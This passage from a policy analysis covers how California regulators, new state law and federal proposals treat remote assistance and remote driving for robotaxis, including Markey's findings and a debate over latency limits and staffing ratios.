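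Since July 1, 2026, the DMV has required companies to staff a telephone line for emergency calls and have someone who knows the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters standing beside a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through its voice link. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo. Officials can also send a message declaring an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars away from it.

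Under the old rules, the DMV could respond to a company's failings only by suspending or revoking its permit, which it rarely did. It can now also reduce the number of cars the company operates, or the hours or area in which they run. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly pointed out that the notice carries no specified penalty.

The new reporting duties are less useful for judging remote assistance. The DMV has dropped its disengagement reports and now requires companies to report each "immobilization" of a driverless car, meaning a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the scene or remotely. If a remote agent's advice gets the car moving again, even after 20 minutes, the company does not have to report the stop as an immobilization. Of the 1,593 long stops in the San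 Francisco blackout, only the 63 or so that ended with a retrieval could have counted. A stop in a traffic lane would also count if one of Tesla's remote operators drove the car away, but Tesla has no driverless service in California.

The CPUC's stoppage reports cover more of these events because they also include long stops that end with remote advice. According to Covington, the DMV's changes did not change the CPUC's requirements. A company must report its trips, miles and stoppages to the CPUC and get the agency's approval for its passenger safety plan. When the DMV let Waymo expand into more of Northern and Southern California in November 2025, Waymo had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated plan.

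Tesla's California service is exempt from all this because its Level 2 cars don't count as autonomous vehicles under state law. But the DMV does not have to accept a company's own description of its system. Under the April rules, it can use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage to decide whether a car's system is Level 3 or higher. It does not appear to have reclassified Tesla's cars.

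The CPUC proceeding in which Tesla filed its February comments, Rulemaking 25-08-013, was still under way in April. The commission has since made airport access easier for permit holders, but it does not appear to have adopted rules on remote staff or Waymo's two proposals for Level 2 services.

### California's new law

State senator Dave Cortese proposed much stricter requirements in Senate Bill 1246, which the labour union SEIU California sponsored. The March version covered remote assistants as well as remote drivers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Both groups would have had to work in the United States and hold a California licence. Companies would also have needed at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times.

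For a fleet of 3,000 cars, that ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty at once, compared with about 70 in February. Filling those posts around the clock would have taken at least 4,200 full-time staff. The bill would have applied only to cars in California, but the proportion would have been the same there. The licence requirement would also have excluded most agents in Michigan and Arizona, since people normally hold a licence from the state where they live.

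The March version would also have required companies to report every month how often remote staff controlled their vehicles, and the state would have published the totals. Those totals could have answered Markey's question about frequency, depending on what counted as control.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder version on September 30, and it takes effect in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its main requirements. Companies must track response times and report to the state every quarter, send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, and make sure their remote drivers work in the United States and have American licences. They can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request. The summary mentions neither the staffing ratio nor the published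 monthly totals.

The effect on Waymo largely depends on who counts as a "remote driver" under the law. If the law follows the DMV's definitions, the requirement doesn't apply to agents who only give advice, and Waymo can keep using its Philippine centres for California. If it also covers remote assistants, as the March version did, Waymo has until July 2028 to move that work to the United States. Tesla already meets the requirement.

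### Markey's report and his letter to NHTSA

On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on the seven companies' answers, with five findings:

1. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in.
2. Only Waymo uses remote staff abroad.
3. Only at Waymo does a substantial share of the remote staff lack a US driver's licence.
4. Latency varies between companies, and each seems to decide for itself how much is too much.
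5. Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school bus case casts doubt on this.

The first three findings come almost directly from the companies' letters, and nobody seems to dispute them. The fourth is accurate, but variation alone doesn't show that any company's delay is unsafe. The fifth is based on one incident, but that is enough to disprove a promise that the car will always catch a bad answer.

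Markey's office concluded in its report that practices varied from company to company, with no federal standards, and that policymakers should set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. It also said that a fully driverless car needs far stricter remote assistance safeguards than one with a human behind the wheel.

The same day, Markey wrote to Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, urging the agency to investigate how the industry uses remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). NHTSA has since pressed the industry about blocked emergency crews and reopened the question of whether Waymo's school bus recall worked. Both issues could involve remote staff, but the agency does not appear to have opened an investigation into remote assistance itself. The Transportation Department also does not seem to have published its answer to Carter, who had asked for an investigation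 of staff abroad.

NHTSA already requires crash reports and can seek recalls, but these mostly apply after something has gone wrong. As an earlier check, it has encouraged companies for nearly a decade to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. According to Covington, the agency neither approves nor comments on them, and companies tend to submit general descriptions. Aurora told Markey that its self-assessment covers remote assistance.

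### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals bear on remote assistance. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AV Safety Data Act | Companies would have to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries | Introduced in the House in July 2025 and the Senate in January 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | A national framework that would override state and local laws on autonomous vehicles | Introduced in the House in February 2026 |
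| Markey's bill on remote staff | Standards for location, latency and qualifications, with reporting requirements | Promised in March 2026, with no clear sign that Markey has introduced it |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Markey introduced the Senate version of the AV Safety Data Act five days before he wrote to the seven companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill's figures on stoppages would show the public where remote help had failed or come too late, but not how often it had worked.

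The SELF DRIVE Act could affect remote staff more, even though it doesn't mention them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in April that the bill would explicitly replace all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles with federal law. California could then lose its licence requirements, its 30-second emergency line and Cortese's law. The committee considered it speculative whether Congress would pass the bill or keep that part of it.

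Smart Cities Dive described a draft House bill that would stop states from regulating automated vehicles, but only those with a safety case on file with NHTSA. Replacing state oversight this way would be a poor trade if NHTSA only filed the documents, as it does with the voluntary self-assessments. If it reviewed the sections on remote staff, as California's DMV now can, companies would face one strict federal review instead of many different state reviews.

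### Should the law set fixed limits?

The companies' best argument against a latency limit is that vehicles are supposed to stay safe even when no remote assistant answers, as Aurora requires of its trucks. If they do, another 100 milliseconds of delay can't make them dangerous. A standard would also have to define when the measurement starts and ends, because companies measure their remote assistance differently.

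Markey's objection that each company sets its own threshold is stronger for remote driving than for advice. A law could limit latency when Tesla's operators take direct control and leave it to companies to show that slow advice does no harm. Such a rule would be easy to write because California defines remote driving and advice separately.

An inspector can check compliance with location and licence rules in minutes, but these rules are crude substitutes for what lawmakers want to know. Cortese and the union argued that requiring California licences would ensure staff know the state's traffic laws. The signed law accepts a licence from any state, so it gives up part of that benefit and mainly keeps the work within the jurisdiction of American courts.

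The industry also objected to the bill's "rigid operational requirements". Its main example was the March version's rule that a technician must reach any incident within ten minutes, even though some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits. That objection was sound, but it doesn't apply to remote staff, who can respond to a car in the desert as quickly as one in San Francisco.

The staffing ratio was a worse idea than a limit on response time. It would have required as many people for a fleet that needs help once a day as for one of the same size that needs it every ten minutes, so companies would have saved nothing on staff by improving their software. A company could meet a response-time limit by either hiring more people or reducing the number of requests. Cortese's complaint that firefighters can't wait for understaffed remote teams is about response time.

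Such a limit would need careful wording. Suppose a company's agents answer 100,000 requests a week, or 5.2 million a year, and the law requires them to answer 99% of each year's requests within 30 seconds. They could answer 52,000 requests late and still comply. Even if all 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout had involved a late answer, they would have made up only about 3% of the late answers allowed. If the law measured compliance for each hour in each city, the same evening would be a clear violation, and companies would have to plan their staffing for the next blackout.
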